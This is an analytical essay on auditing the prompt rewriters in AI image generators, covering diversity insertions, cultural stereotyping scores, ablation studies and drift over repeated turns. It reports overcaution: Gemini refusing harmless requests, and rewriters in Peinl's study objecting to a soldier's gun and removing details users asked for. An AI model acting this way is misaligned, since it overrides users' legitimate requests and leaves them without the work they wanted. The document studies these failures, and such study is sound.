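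Users inferred some of the added words from the pictures. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) describes how Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". The picture showed a Black woman holding a sign that said "BLACK". A similar prompt produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". If the system had added a word to the end of the prompt, the generator would have rendered it as the sign's text. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the magazine that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". Neither source says whether a language model chose the words, so the system changed the prompt but may not have used a rewriting layer.

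With DALL·E 3, the language model that wrote the prompts took over this job. In December 2023, Leben got ChatGPT to repeat its instructions, under which it had to give each person's descent and gender and use all descents with "EQUAL probability". Users had posted almost the same wording in another forum thread, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, so the text is more likely to be genuine. OpenAI had apparently replaced world population weights with equal shares. The six example descents included both "Caucasian" and "White" but no East Asian group, so a model that kept strictly to the list would have made a third of people white and none East Asian.

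The instructions also contained the rule "Adjust only human descriptions", which looks like a remedy for cases such as the potato kings. It would not have stopped the rewriter from adding the listeners, because inventing two people and describing them still adjusts only human descriptions. Conitzer found in January 2024 that OpenAI had removed the diversity rule. Conitzer and Leben say they can't be sure why.

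The next month, users found that Google's Gemini app, which had added the ability to generate images of people, produced racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused the feature. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The tuning meant to show a range of people had failed to account for cases that "should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

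Raghavan doesn't mention a rewriter, and "tuning" could mean further training, written instructions or both. Gemini is therefore good evidence that a rule about diversity can override historical context, but it doesn't establish that prompt rewriting failed. Raghavan's account of what users should get is still useful. A request for football players or someone walking a dog may call for a range of people, while a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what it describes. This distinction is close to the first and third questions above.

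Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how diversity instructions affect historical accuracy. They used 756 records of who took part in historical events and had DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion draw the participants, with and without an added phrase asking for diversity. One score was the share of seven racial groups that a picture correctly included or left out. For DALL·E 3, it fell from 64.9% to about 56.5% with either of two phrases. When a language model first retrieved facts about the participants from Wikipedia and added them to the instructions, the score rose to between 68.6% and 69.5%, slightly above the original. Diversity instructions can therefore be compatible with historical accuracy if the system checks the context first. The researchers added the phrases themselves, so these figures don't measure the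 effect of what a commercial rewriter would add. DALL·E 3 also rewrote prompts by default, so even the 64.9% probably reflects some intervention.

### The case for intervening

The best argument for demographic rewriting is the example of the 20 successful people. A user who asks for "a successful person" hasn't specified a race or gender. If the rewriter doesn't add them, the generator's training data determines them, in the same way every time. One commenter in the forum thread about ethnicity argues that if pictures keep showing doctors as white men, people will keep thinking of white men as the norm, and the next generation of training data will contain more of the same pictures.

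Critics can accept all of this and still object to the method. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the DALL·E 2 change "a sticking plaster" that did not address the social causes. Users also object that nobody told them about the change. The developer who started that forum thread wanted OpenAI to disclose the practice so that customers could decide whether to accept it.

Supporters also have to choose a target. Conitzer and Leben compare the options using a hypothetical set of 100 pictures of American doctors. If the five racial groups of the US census were equally likely, 20 of the doctors would be Black. Matching the general population would give 14, and matching the profession would give 6. With no intervention, the number might be lower still. An auditor who calls a rewriter biased has to say which target it should have met. OpenAI admits in the DALL·E 3 card that its default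 may not match the makeup of any specific culture or region. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI said much the same in its 2025 card for GPT-4o's image generation and added that the system should follow users' explicit preferences.

These targets apply to sets of pictures, so an auditor can't check them against a single picture of one doctor. If the request leaves ethnicity open and the context doesn't settle it, a single rewrite that makes the doctor Black, white or anything else passes the test. Only repeated runs can show whether the overall mix is defensible. A rewriter that tries to fit the whole range into one picture will often change the subject by turning one doctor into a group.

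### Peinl's study of rewriting to reduce bias

*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025) tested the use of language models to remove bias from prompts. Most of the 41 prompts, such as "a happy couple" and a range of occupations, came from earlier research. Five were historical requests of the kind that had embarrassed Google, and five were long, specific prompts from Civitai, a site where people share AI images. Four language models (ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral) each analyzed every prompt for likely bias and wrote new versions. Three openly available generators then each made four images from each model's rewrites of a prompt and four from the original, for a total of 2,460 images.

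For short requests, the method worked. This table gives the results for job prompts with one of the generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Prompt written by | Women | People who appeared non-white | Job prompts whose four images showed nobody of the underrepresented gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (original) | 39.0% | 25.4% | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 46.6% | 56.9% | 1 |
| Claude | 44.1% | 54.4% | 0 |
| Llama | 45.9% | 47.5% | 7 |
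| Mistral | 49.1% | 56.1% | 2 |

Each row covers only about 60 people, so the differences between the four language models may mean little. The rise in non-white people is too large and consistent to attribute to chance. Whether the rise is the right size depends on the target, as Peinl recognizes. Fewer than 3% of professional firefighters in Germany are women, but a set of four pictures can only show no women or at least 25%.

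The rewriters handled most of the historical prompts correctly. Among the exceptions, Mistral made three of four kings of England female, and ChatGPT specified a female pope. Attempts to avoid one stereotype sometimes led to another. For example, ChatGPT's prompts for an Ethiopian car produced cars in the colors of the Ethiopian flag.

The language models handled detailed prompts worse. They flagged problems throughout and removed things the users had plainly asked for. They objected to a soldier having a gun and to reproducing Doctor Strange, a copyrighted character. Mistral changed the soldier request to four female soldiers. Peinl concludes that rewriting detailed prompts led in "many cases" to pictures that no longer fit the original, but that this seldom happened with underspecified prompts.

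This makes sense, because a complete request leaves a rewriter little to add, and most of what it can still do is override what the user asked for. Five prompts are far too few to give a rate, and these models had been told to look for bias, which presumably made them more likely to change a request than a rewriter told to add detail. Peinl also left out commercial generators because they often have their own rewriters, so the study is evidence about similar systems. It is still a good reason to include long prompts in any audit, since short requests alone would have shown Peinl's rewriters almost entirely at their best.

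### A scoring sheet and two borderline cases

The four questions turn into a simple score for each change.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Yes to question 1, 2 or 3 | Unwanted |
| Yes only to question 4, and the change adds a person or something prominent | Unwanted |
| Yes only to question 4, and the change is small | Minor |
| No to all four | Acceptable, but check the pattern over repeated runs |

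A policy reason for a change goes in a separate column and doesn't affect the score. Two people should score the changes independently and record their disagreements in the log, since a disagreement often means the request itself was ambiguous.

Both borderline cases are DALL·E 3 rewrites that developers posted on OpenAI's forum. In the first, from the thread about ethnicity, a happy child named Kate makes pizza with her friends in a colorful kitchen. The second, from *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, was posted by a developer who had told a story from childhood to the journaling app he or she was building. ChatGPT turned the story into an image prompt. On a farm in the early 1990s, a burst of water from the road soaks a pickup truck driven by a man named Leroy Cook, while a boy, his parents and his younger brother look on.

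| Case | Change | Questions answered yes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | Kate becomes a Caucasian girl | None | Acceptable |
| Pizza | Her friends become two boys (Hispanic and Black) and two girls (South Asian and Middle-Eastern) | None | Acceptable |
| Pizza | Her name gives way to "who shall remain anonymous" | 4 | Minor |
| Farm | Leroy Cook becomes a Middle-Eastern man | 3, given the full story | Unwanted |
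| Farm | The water soaks the driver instead of the truck | 1 | Unwanted |
| Farm | The boy becomes Hispanic, his mother South Asian, his father Black and his brother white | 3, given the full story | Unwanted |

The developer in the pizza case wanted the rewriter to leave ethnicity out and "let the model do its thing". But the friends have to look like someone, and nothing in the request rules these children out, so one rewrite like this is fine. If every group of friends contains exactly one child of each descent, though, users will notice the formula, and the auditor should report the pattern. The phrase about anonymity is odder. Removing the name matters little, because an ordinary first name hardly affects a picture, but the word "anonymous" might lead a generator to hide the girl's face.

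The family on the farm is harder to score. Adoption or remarriage could explain these four people, so the wording of the prompt doesn't exclude them, although most readers would expect some family resemblance. The developer admitted that the prompt hadn't mentioned race or even a country. The added descents are arguably acceptable if scored against that text alone, but they are wrong for the user's story, which described a real childhood and real people. The rewriter didn't have that information, because the prompt ChatGPT wrote for it left out that the scene was a memory.

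## Measuring additions and tracing them into the image

An auditor who scored rewrites one at a time would catch the koala in front of the Australian politician but would pass snow added behind a lawyer in Finland, because it does snow there. The snow is only recognizable as a problem when it also appears in rewrites about Finnish advertising, politics and family life. To find such a pattern, an auditor has to measure additions over hundreds of rewrites and then work out which additions reach the image. Urman and colleagues did both in their September 2026 audit and released the prompts, revised texts and code, so other auditors can copy the method.

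### The WORLDVIEW benchmark

Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts from 280 short English prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room". The prompts cover 14 areas, including housing, work, religion, politics and advertising, with 20 prompts in each. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote them together so that the wording wouldn't assume a Western setting.

Each of the 280 prompts has a baseline version, in English with no place named, and 31 versions that name a place in a language people use there. "A living room" becomes "a living room in Italy", written in Italian. Native speakers checked the machine translations. There are 15 languages, and some places appear in more than one, such as Switzerland, which has German, French and Italian versions. This makes 8,960 versions in total.

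The researchers sent the whole set to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. After refusals, they had 8,808, 8,960 and 8,855 rewrites to analyze.

Only the last of these audits can still be repeated. OpenAI's *Images*, the reference page for its image API, lists DALL·E 3 as retired and GPT-Image-1.5 as still available. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* set a shutdown date of June 24, 2026 for all Imagen models, but a copy of Google's changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026) later listed the date for Imagen 4 as August 17.

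The GPT-Image results cover only gpt-5.4-nano, a small rewriter that the researchers chose to save money. OpenAI has listed a dozen chat models that can rewrite prompts, including the much larger gpt-5.5, which might add more or less content.

### Markedness

The first score measures how far naming a place moves the rewrite. A sentence encoder, which is a small language model, turns each revised prompt into a long list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. For a base prompt p, a system m and a context c, the Contextual Markedness Score is

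CMS(p, m, c) = 1 − cos(e(p, m, ∅), e(p, m, c))

e(p, m, c) is the vector for the revised prompt with the place named, and e(p, m, ∅) is the vector for the one without. Suppose the rewriter adds a sofa, a rug and a lamp to "a living room" when no place is named. If the American version also has a fireplace and the cosine is 0.80, the score is 0.20. If the Finnish version adds birch furniture and a snowy forest outside the window, the cosine might fall to 0.55, for a score of 0.45. A context's score is the average over all its prompts.

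The name comes from linguistics, where the "unmarked" member of a pair is the one people treat as the default. A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a Finnish living room probably should look different from an unspecified one.

One objection is that naming a country raises the distance even if the rewriter adds nothing else, because the encoder also reads the word "Finland". Urman and colleagues reply that the score is descriptive and that they are interested in the asymmetry between countries, all of which are named. This is a fair but incomplete answer, because the encoder may place "Finland" further from an unspecified living room than it places "the United States". An auditor can check this by calculating the same distance for the original prompts, with and without the country.

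Differences in language and chance also raise the score. In the non-English contexts, the language changes along with the place, and about half of GPT-Image's rewrites were also machine-translated before the comparison. Two rewrites of the same prompt are rarely identical, so a country that made no difference would still score above zero, and the audit includes no estimate of how far above. The researchers may already have the data for an estimate, because they generated up to five DALL·E 3 images per prompt and analyzed only the first. The average distance between repeated rewrites of one baseline prompt would show how much of the American score is noise.

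They did rule out one simple explanation. The length of the revised prompt accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in markedness.

### Flattening

The second score is meant to detect a small set of words that the rewriter uses for a country whatever the topic. For every rewrite, the researchers listed the content words that appear in the revised prompt but not in the original. They reduced these words to dictionary form and removed place names, since a prompt about Egypt can be expected to contain "Cairo". They then pooled the remaining words for each context and gave each word a TF-IDF score, a standard measure that is high for words that are frequent in one pool and rare in the others.

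The Cultural Flattening Score has two parts:

- **Prevalence** is the share of the different words inserted for a context that score above a threshold. The threshold is the 75th percentile of all scores for that system.
- **Spread** is the share of prompts whose rewrite contains at least one of the context's ten highest-scoring words.

CFS(m, c) = (Prevalence + Spread) / 2

Suppose a rewriter inserts 1,000 different words across the 280 prompts for one country, and 180 of them score above the threshold. Prevalence is 180 / 1,000 = 0.18. If at least one of the top ten words appears in 258 of the 280 rewrites, spread is 0.92, and the flattening score is (0.18 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.55. These counts are invented, but GPT-Image did score 0.55 for Finland in Swedish.

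The arithmetic mean does not penalize contexts where one part is high and the other low, although Urman and colleagues give that as their reason for choosing it over the geometric mean. A country with 0.55 on both parts would get the same 0.55 as the lopsided example above, which the geometric mean would score at 0.41. The highest-scoring contexts in the audit are lopsided in this way: they have few distinctive words, but those words turn up nearly everywhere. Auditors should report both parts and focus mainly on spread, which detects snow in a prompt about advertising.

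The threshold and the choice of ten words are also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers tried other values and compared the resulting country rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ stayed between 0.77 and 0.91, so the broad order is fairly reliable, but small differences between countries ranked close together aren't.

### What the rewriters added

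The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Markedness was highest for Finland in Finnish, reaching 0.47 with DALL·E 3, and the Middle Eastern and North African contexts were close behind. The full rankings were only moderately similar across systems, with τ between 0.57 and 0.67.

Flattening was worst for Switzerland and Finland. All three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 in every system. In these highest-scoring contexts, 77% to 96% of the rewrites contained at least one of the top ten words. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

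The researchers published the ten most distinctive inserted words for each context and system. The words below were in the top ten for all three systems.

| Context | Shared distinctive words |
|---|---|
| Switzerland (German) | alps, alpine, chalet, snow, lake, meadow |
| Finland (Finnish) | snow, snowy, winter, pine, forest, nordic, scandinavian |
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, desert |
| Mexico (Spanish) | papel, picado (cut-paper decorations), tacos, colonial |
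| United Kingdom (English) | union, jack, decker (from "double-decker"), telephone |
| United States (English) | suburban |

Many of the rewrites behind this table would look harmless on their own. When asked for a person doing sports in Egypt, DALL·E 3's rewriter described someone running along the Nile in Cairo with the pyramids in the background. The pyramids are reasonable in that one picture, but less so when the rewriter also adds them to requests that have nothing to do with sightseeing.

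The two scores measure different things. Switzerland had only moderate markedness but the highest flattening, while some Arabic-speaking contexts had high markedness and moderate flattening. In those Arabic-speaking contexts, the rewriter changed a lot but used a wider vocabulary, or used local words only for topics they suited. An auditor who calculated only markedness would have missed Switzerland's high flattening.

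Deciding whether a narrow vocabulary amounts to a stereotype takes judgment. The researchers read the top 20 words for each context and looked for familiar clichés. Someone has to read the lists anyway, because the software makes mistakes. For example, "opus" is one of the most distinctive Australian words, presumably because the software treated "Opera" in Sydney Opera House as the plural of "opus".

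### Why matching words don't identify the source

Urman and colleagues measured how much of the added content reaches the picture, since users don't see the revised prompt. They had a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, describe every picture, then compared the 20 most distinctive words in each country's descriptions with the 20 most distinctive in its revised prompts. On average, 33% of the visually distinctive words for GPT-Image were already distinctive in the revised prompts, compared with 44% for DALL·E 3 and 46% for Imagen.

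These figures could overstate or understate the rewriter's effect on the images. A generator asked for a scene in Finland might draw snow anyway, so if the rewriter added "snow", the word would match even though adding it made no difference. A word just outside the top 20 in the revised text would not be counted, even though it could be the reason something appears in the picture.

*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025), an independent study of DALL·E 3, has the same difficulty. Alsudais asked for pictures of people from 206 countries doing five everyday activities and labeled by hand which pictures showed traditional clothing. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the revised prompts for pictures with traditional clothing and in 16.6% of those for pictures without it.

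The activity in the prompt could explain much of the gap, which makes it weaker evidence against the rewriter than it looks. "Traditional" appeared in 88% of the revised prompts about cooking and in about 1% of those about working on a laptop. In a prompt about cooking, the word may describe the food. The rewrite for a Saudi couple used it once for their clothes and once for the dish. The laptop prompt also asked for a single person, and the pictures were often cropped at the chest, so there was less clothing to label. The study also covered Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose interface returned no revised prompts, and 25.7% of its pictures showed traditional clothing, not far below DALL·E 3's 31.1%. Nobody outside Google can tell from those pictures whether a rewriter was involved.

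### The ablation

To separate the rewriter from the generator, Urman and colleagues took the generator out of the commercial system and replaced it with ones they controlled:

1. They took the original prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English, along with the baseline prompts that name no country.
2. They took the revised versions of the same prompts that gpt-5.4-nano had written for GPT-Image.
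3. They sent both versions to two openly available generators with no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 Dev, with the same settings for each.
4. The vision-language model described every picture.
5. They compared the descriptions pair by pair, so that each picture from an original prompt was matched with the picture from its own rewrite.

The ablation supports a causal claim because the researchers, not the system, decided which text the generator received. In the commercial products, the word "Australia" reaches the rewriter and probably the generator too, so it could cause both the kangaroo in the text and the kangaroo in the picture. In the ablation, both prompts say "Australia", so the generator's associations with the country can affect both pictures, and a consistent difference between them must come from the rewriting. This also answers much of the objection about country names.

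The table gives the results by country. "Distance" is the median distance between a picture's description and the description for the same prompt with no country named.

| Country | FLUX.2: distance, original → revised | FLUX.2: change in flattening | SDXL: distance, original → revised | SDXL: change in flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.588 → 0.698 | +52% | 0.647 → 0.708 | +34% |
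| Australia | 0.583 → 0.660 | +9% | 0.691 → 0.707 | +22% |
| United States | 0.529 → 0.627 | +1% | 0.601 → 0.647 | +7% |
| India | 0.692 → 0.743 | +2% | 0.775 → 0.780 | +4% |

The distance rose in all eight comparisons, and every increase except the one for India with SDXL was statistically significant. But most of the distance was present before any rewriting. For the United Kingdom with FLUX.2, naming the country alone produced a distance of 0.588, and the rewriter added only 0.110.

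Mean flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with FLUX.2. These scores don't seem to be on the same scale as the 0.55 for Finland. Some of the individual scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so the researchers seem to have added prevalence and spread here without dividing by two. That doesn't affect the percentage changes, which are about 16% for each generator. The effect was uneven, and the United Kingdom alone accounts for about 80% of the total rise with FLUX.2 and half of it with SDXL.

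The results for single words are easier to interpret. With FLUX.2, "telephone" appeared in none of the descriptions of British pictures made from original prompts and in 6.9% of those made from revised prompts, or about 19 of 274. The researchers tested such changes with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the word appears in one description but not the other. If the rewriter had no effect, each of those 19 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 19 going the same way would be about 4 in a million. The word "union", from Union Jack, rose from 11.7% to 40.1%, so the generator drew some flags from the original prompts and the rewriter more than tripled their frequency. Deserts in the Australian pictures went from none to 14.3%.

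India is different because the generators already produced clichés without the rewriter. The distinctive items in FLUX.2's images were bindis, dhotis and curry for the original prompts, and marigolds, rangoli patterns and the Taj Mahal for the revised ones. The rewriter largely replaced one set of clichés with another, which may be why India's overall scores hardly changed.

### Objections to the ablation

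The picture descriptions come from another model, which has its own biases. Urman and colleagues reply that the same model described both pictures in each pair, so a general tendency to mention flags would affect both. In what they call an informal check, they also compared 150 pictures with their descriptions by hand and found no invented cultural content. Finding none in 150 means the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, but that is too low to explain the British flags.

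The comparison doesn't cancel every bias. If the describing model recognizes a Union Jack every time but often misses a rangoli pattern, the audit will understate what the rewriter did to the Indian pictures. Leaving the country out of the instruction, which was only "Describe this image in detail", does help. Alsudais found that models asked to score how well a picture matched its prompt gave higher scores to pictures with traditional clothing when the prompt named a country. GPT-4.1 mini gave those pictures an average of 80.0 out of 100, against 74.4 for the rest, and the difference reversed slightly when the country was removed from the text. An auditor who relied on such scores could end up rewarding a rewriter for adding stereotypes.

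A more serious limitation is the narrow coverage. The main ablation used one rewriter and four English-speaking countries, and so left out Finland, Switzerland and Egypt, where the text audit had found some of the most obvious clichés. The researchers had a good reason to stay with English, because the language of a prompt also changes what generators draw. While the paper was under review, they added a case study of Switzerland to deal with this. They made pictures of the 280 scenes under three conditions:

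1. The prompt in German, French or Italian, without rewriting
2. The prompt in English with "in Switzerland" added, without rewriting
3. A rewrite of the English prompt from condition 2

Language explains the difference between conditions 1 and 2, and the rewriter explains the difference between conditions 2 and 3. Rewriting introduced words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue", while the change of language was associated with "billboard", "shrine" and "stovetop". This is reasonable evidence that the clichés came from the rewriter rather than the language.

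The distances in the case study are less convincing. The researchers report a median distance of 0.78 between the SDXL pictures made from rewrites and the version with no country, and call it a substantial shift. But they don't report the distance for condition 2, which is the relevant comparison. In the main ablation, SDXL pictures from unrevised prompts were already 0.60 to 0.78 from the baseline, so 0.78 for Switzerland could reflect a large effect of rewriting or hardly any. The rewriter also received English text, whereas the Swiss prompts in the main audit were in German, French and Italian.

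Revised prompts are also much longer than originals, and Zeng and colleagues' experiment with repeated prompts showed that length alone can change what a generator does. The ablation doesn't control for this, but the auditor could easily do so by adding "in Australia" to the end of the rewritten baseline prompt, which is long but names no country. If pictures from that text contain as many deserts as pictures from the real Australian rewrite, the deserts come from added detail in general rather than from the Australian additions. That result would surprise me, since the revised text already named most of the things that appeared in the pictures, but nobody has run the test.

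The ablation measures how a commercial rewriter's text affects the images from two other generators. GPT-Image-1.5 might follow the text more closely than SDXL does, or have stronger default tendencies.

### Tracing one addition to its source

The same design works for a single addition, such as the girl who appeared beside the birthday cake. The auditor collects 30 rewrites of "a birthday cake with candles", makes one picture from each, and makes 30 more from the original prompt. The rewriter's effect is the difference in how often a girl appears in the two sets. If a girl appears in 24 of the pictures from rewrites and 3 of the others, the rewriter raised the rate from 10% to 80%.

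The measurement should include all 30 rewrites, including any that don't mention a girl. Using only those that do would measure how the generator responds to the word "girl" rather than how often the whole system adds a girl. The text of the rewrites then helps explain the result.

| Is the girl in the revised text? | Pictures from the original prompt | Pictures from the revised prompt | Likely source |
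|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Rarely show her | Often show her | The rewriter |
| Yes | Often show her | Often show her | Either would have added her |
| Yes | Rarely show her | Rarely show her | The rewriter, but the generator ignored it |
| No | Often show her | Often show her | The generator |
| No | Rarely show her | Often show her | The generator, prompted by other added words such as "balloons" |

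In the last row, an auditor who searched the revised text only for people would wrongly conclude that the rewriter was not responsible for the girl, who would seldom have appeared without the balloons it added.

Ideally, both sets of pictures come from the product's own generator. Imagen 4 allowed this while it was available, because developers could switch off its rewriter. For OpenAI's models, a possible substitute is to collect revised prompts through the Responses API and then send both the originals and the rewrites to the same image model through the Image API, which OpenAI describes as calling that model directly.

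With this route, the auditor can't confirm that the text reaches the image model unchanged. OpenAI states that its GPT Image models don't return a revised prompt through the Image API, but it doesn't say whether the prompt is revised. If a hidden step expanded both versions, it would probably make the two sets of pictures more alike. A large difference would therefore still be good evidence that the rewriter's changes affected the pictures, but a small difference wouldn't rule that out.

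### Adapting the design to another attribute

Urman and colleagues suggest using the same scores and ablation for other social attributes, such as gender. An auditor could write a few hundred scenes with "a person" as the baseline, then make versions with "a woman" and "a man", all in English. Comparing the results would show what the rewriter does when the prompt leaves gender unspecified and what it adds when the prompt specifies it.

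The list of words to ignore should now contain words that merely repeat the attribute, such as "female" and "she", instead of country names. Words that interpret the attribute, such as "graceful", should stay in the analysis. The researchers made the same distinction when they removed "Finland" but kept "Nordic".

The flattening score works poorly for an attribute with only two or three values because TF-IDF, in its usual form, gives no weight to a word that appears in every pool. With 31 countries, this removes only the most general vocabulary, but with two genders, a word that the rewriter adds to 200 prompts about women and one about men would score zero. It is simpler to compare how often each word appears in the two versions of the same scenes and apply McNemar's test to the differences.

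The number of scenes also matters. With about 270 pairs per country, the audit could distinguish an increase from chance only if it was around five percentage points or more. With 50 scenes, a five-point increase is two or three pictures, which could easily be chance.

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) is a useful model for the picture half of the audit. The researchers studied generators in which a built-in language model interprets the prompt under written instructions but doesn't produce a revised prompt that anyone can read, so their results are only indirect evidence about commercial rewriters. They made ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts, most of them built around occupations, and fixed the random seeds, the numbers that determine the noise a picture starts from. An auditor can likewise remove some of the chance variation between the two pictures in a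 pair by giving them the same seed. One vision-language model judged the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people pictured, and two others checked its answers.

They also scored only the attributes that the prompt left open. For "a male computer programmer", they ignored gender and scored the other attributes. This matters because naming one attribute can change the others. Requests for a female civil engineer often produced a white woman with blonde hair, and an audit of gender alone would have marked those images correct.

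Park and colleagues had a language model turn its internal representations of neutral prompts back into words, both with and without its instructions. The versions without instructions contained far fewer gendered terms. People who operate a separate rewriter can make a similar comparison by running it once with the full instructions and once with only a bare request to expand the prompt. If the additions disappear with the bare request, the operator knows to edit the instructions, but if they persist, they probably come from the language model itself.

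## Testing for drift and escalation over repeated turns

Tracing the girl beside the birthday cake to the rewriter explains only one picture. In a chat assistant, the user can ask for more changes, and what happens to the girl in the next picture depends on the input the rewriter receives before it writes the new prompt.

### How an addition comes back

Suppose the user's second message is "make the icing blue". An assistant that keeps the whole conversation now has the user's two messages, the first revised prompt and perhaps the first picture. Its own revised prompt is the most detailed description it has. If it edits that prompt to change the icing, the second revised prompt will include the girl, the balloons and the wooden table alongside the candles. The generator receives one text that doesn't distinguish what the user asked for from what the rewriter made up.

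Carrying details over is often right. Someone who asks for blue icing usually wants the same picture with blue icing, and a user who saw the girl and didn't object may be happy with her. But carrying details over leads to drift if the rewriter also adds something new each time, which is likely when its instructions are to enrich every prompt.

Details the generator adds can also enter the prompt through the picture. If the generator draws curtains that no text mentioned, an assistant that looks at the picture may describe them in the next prompt. *Learning How To Ask* (2024), a paper on models that convert between text and images, describes this loop, in which a caption of a generated picture includes details the generator invented and the next picture introduces more. Starting from "a happy day", the images moved from a wedding photoshoot to a generic garden walk. All of them still fit the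 original words, so an auditor who checked only whether each picture satisfied the request would have passed every one.

A request for "more" can also amplify content that the rewriter added. If the prompt describes only a cake with candles, "make it more festive" might produce extra candles and brighter icing. If the rewriter has added a children's party around the cake, the same request can produce more children, more balloons and a bigger room.

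The alternative is to rewrite from the user's own words every time. The rewriter would then get "a birthday cake with candles" and "make the icing blue", without its earlier text. It would still add things, but the additions would not build on those from earlier turns. The pictures would be less consistent, because a dog could replace the girl in the second one.

According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, many systems carry forward only the last image and the current prompt. They no longer have the first request to correct errors against. Small errors then build up over repeated turns, while each image looks acceptable beside the previous one. An auditor who compares each image only with the previous one will also miss this buildup.

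### What ten turns could do

A simple model shows how quickly small changes could add up. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any product.

Suppose each detail the user asked for survives a turn with probability s, and the rewriter adds a new details per turn and keeps them all. After t turns:

- share of requested details left = sᵗ
- additions = a × t

With s = 0.95 and t = 10, about 60% of the requested details survive. If the user originally gave ten details and the rewriter adds three per turn, the final prompt has about 6 requested details and 30 added ones, so only a sixth of it is what the user asked for. A rewriter that started from the user's words each time would produce a prompt with about 9.5 requested details and 3 additions at every turn, so about three-quarters of it would be what the user asked for.

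After ten turns, 90% of the details remain if s, the share that survives each turn, is 0.99, but only 35% remain if it is 0.90. Long conversations are useful because they make small differences in s easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling 0.95 from 0.99 at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs to follow about 280 details per system through one turn, but only about 27 through ten.

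Three other assumptions matter:

- **Lost details never return.** If the first request is still in the conversation, the rewriter can restore them. If it restores half of the missing details each turn, the share settles at about 91% instead of falling to 60%. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives a small example from text generation, in which the model Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit on its second and third turns and complied again on the fourth, after a reminder of the original rules.
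- **Additions never fade.** If they also survive with probability 0.95, there are 24 after ten turns instead of 30.
- **The prompt has unlimited room.** A rewriter limited to 80 words, as in the instructions Betker and colleagues gave GPT-4, can't fit 30 additions beside the original request. New details would have to replace old ones, possibly including the user's.

The constant rate is also an assumption, and experiments on similar systems give some reason to doubt it.

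### Language models rewriting their own text

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had language models rewrite a text 50 times, each time starting from the previous version. They used six models, 20 starting texts and five repeats of each chain. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. After every step, software scored the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

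To find out whether chains with different beginnings ended up alike, the researchers fitted a straight line:

final value = A + B × starting value

If B is 1, the differences between the starting texts remain in full. If B is near zero, every chain ends in about the same place, which the researchers call an attractor. Its position is A / (1 − B), and its strength is 1 − B.

Attraction was weakest when the task was to rephrase a text, stronger when it was to take inspiration from one, and strongest when it was to continue one. This suggests that a rewriter told to add interesting details should drift more than one that may only rephrase, because it has more freedom. Results after the first step also did not reliably predict later results. In the inspiration task, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

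Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Text can therefore drift without escalating, and a model with safety training may make it milder each time. This is only mildly reassuring, though, because the classifier measured rude or disrespectful language, which is a poor proxy for what makes a picture violent or sexual.

In the main experiments of *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), language models translated English documents into other languages and back 100 times. By the end of one chain, a lorry driver fined for losing a load of slabs had become a small car that received compensation after an explosion. Another language model checked how many of each original document's facts survived. In chains that used two models and passed through both French and Thai, the score fell to 0.063 out of 1 by the tenth round and 0.04 by the hundredth, so nearly all the loss occurred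 in the first ten rounds.

The researchers also tested rephrasing, which is closer to what a prompt rewriter does, on 30 news articles. Facts disappeared more steadily than in the translation chains, and the loss had not clearly leveled off after 100 rounds. In the translation chains, stricter instructions preserved more, as did lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. With the temperature almost at zero, the score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held. All the models were small (seven to nine billion parameters), so a current commercial rewriter would probably lose fewer facts per round.

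### Loops between pictures and captions

In a second group of experiments, one model generates an image from a prompt, another describes the image, and the description becomes the next prompt.

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran 700 such loops for 100 steps each, using the generator SDXL and the captioning model LLaVA. They started from 100 deliberately varied prompts and tried seven temperatures. The captions moved away from their starting points quickly, and the size of each change settled after about 20 steps. One loop began with a prime minister working on a peace deal, moved to people reading in a library and ended with a luxurious red room. The final captions from all the loops fell into 12 groups, with themes such as stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors.

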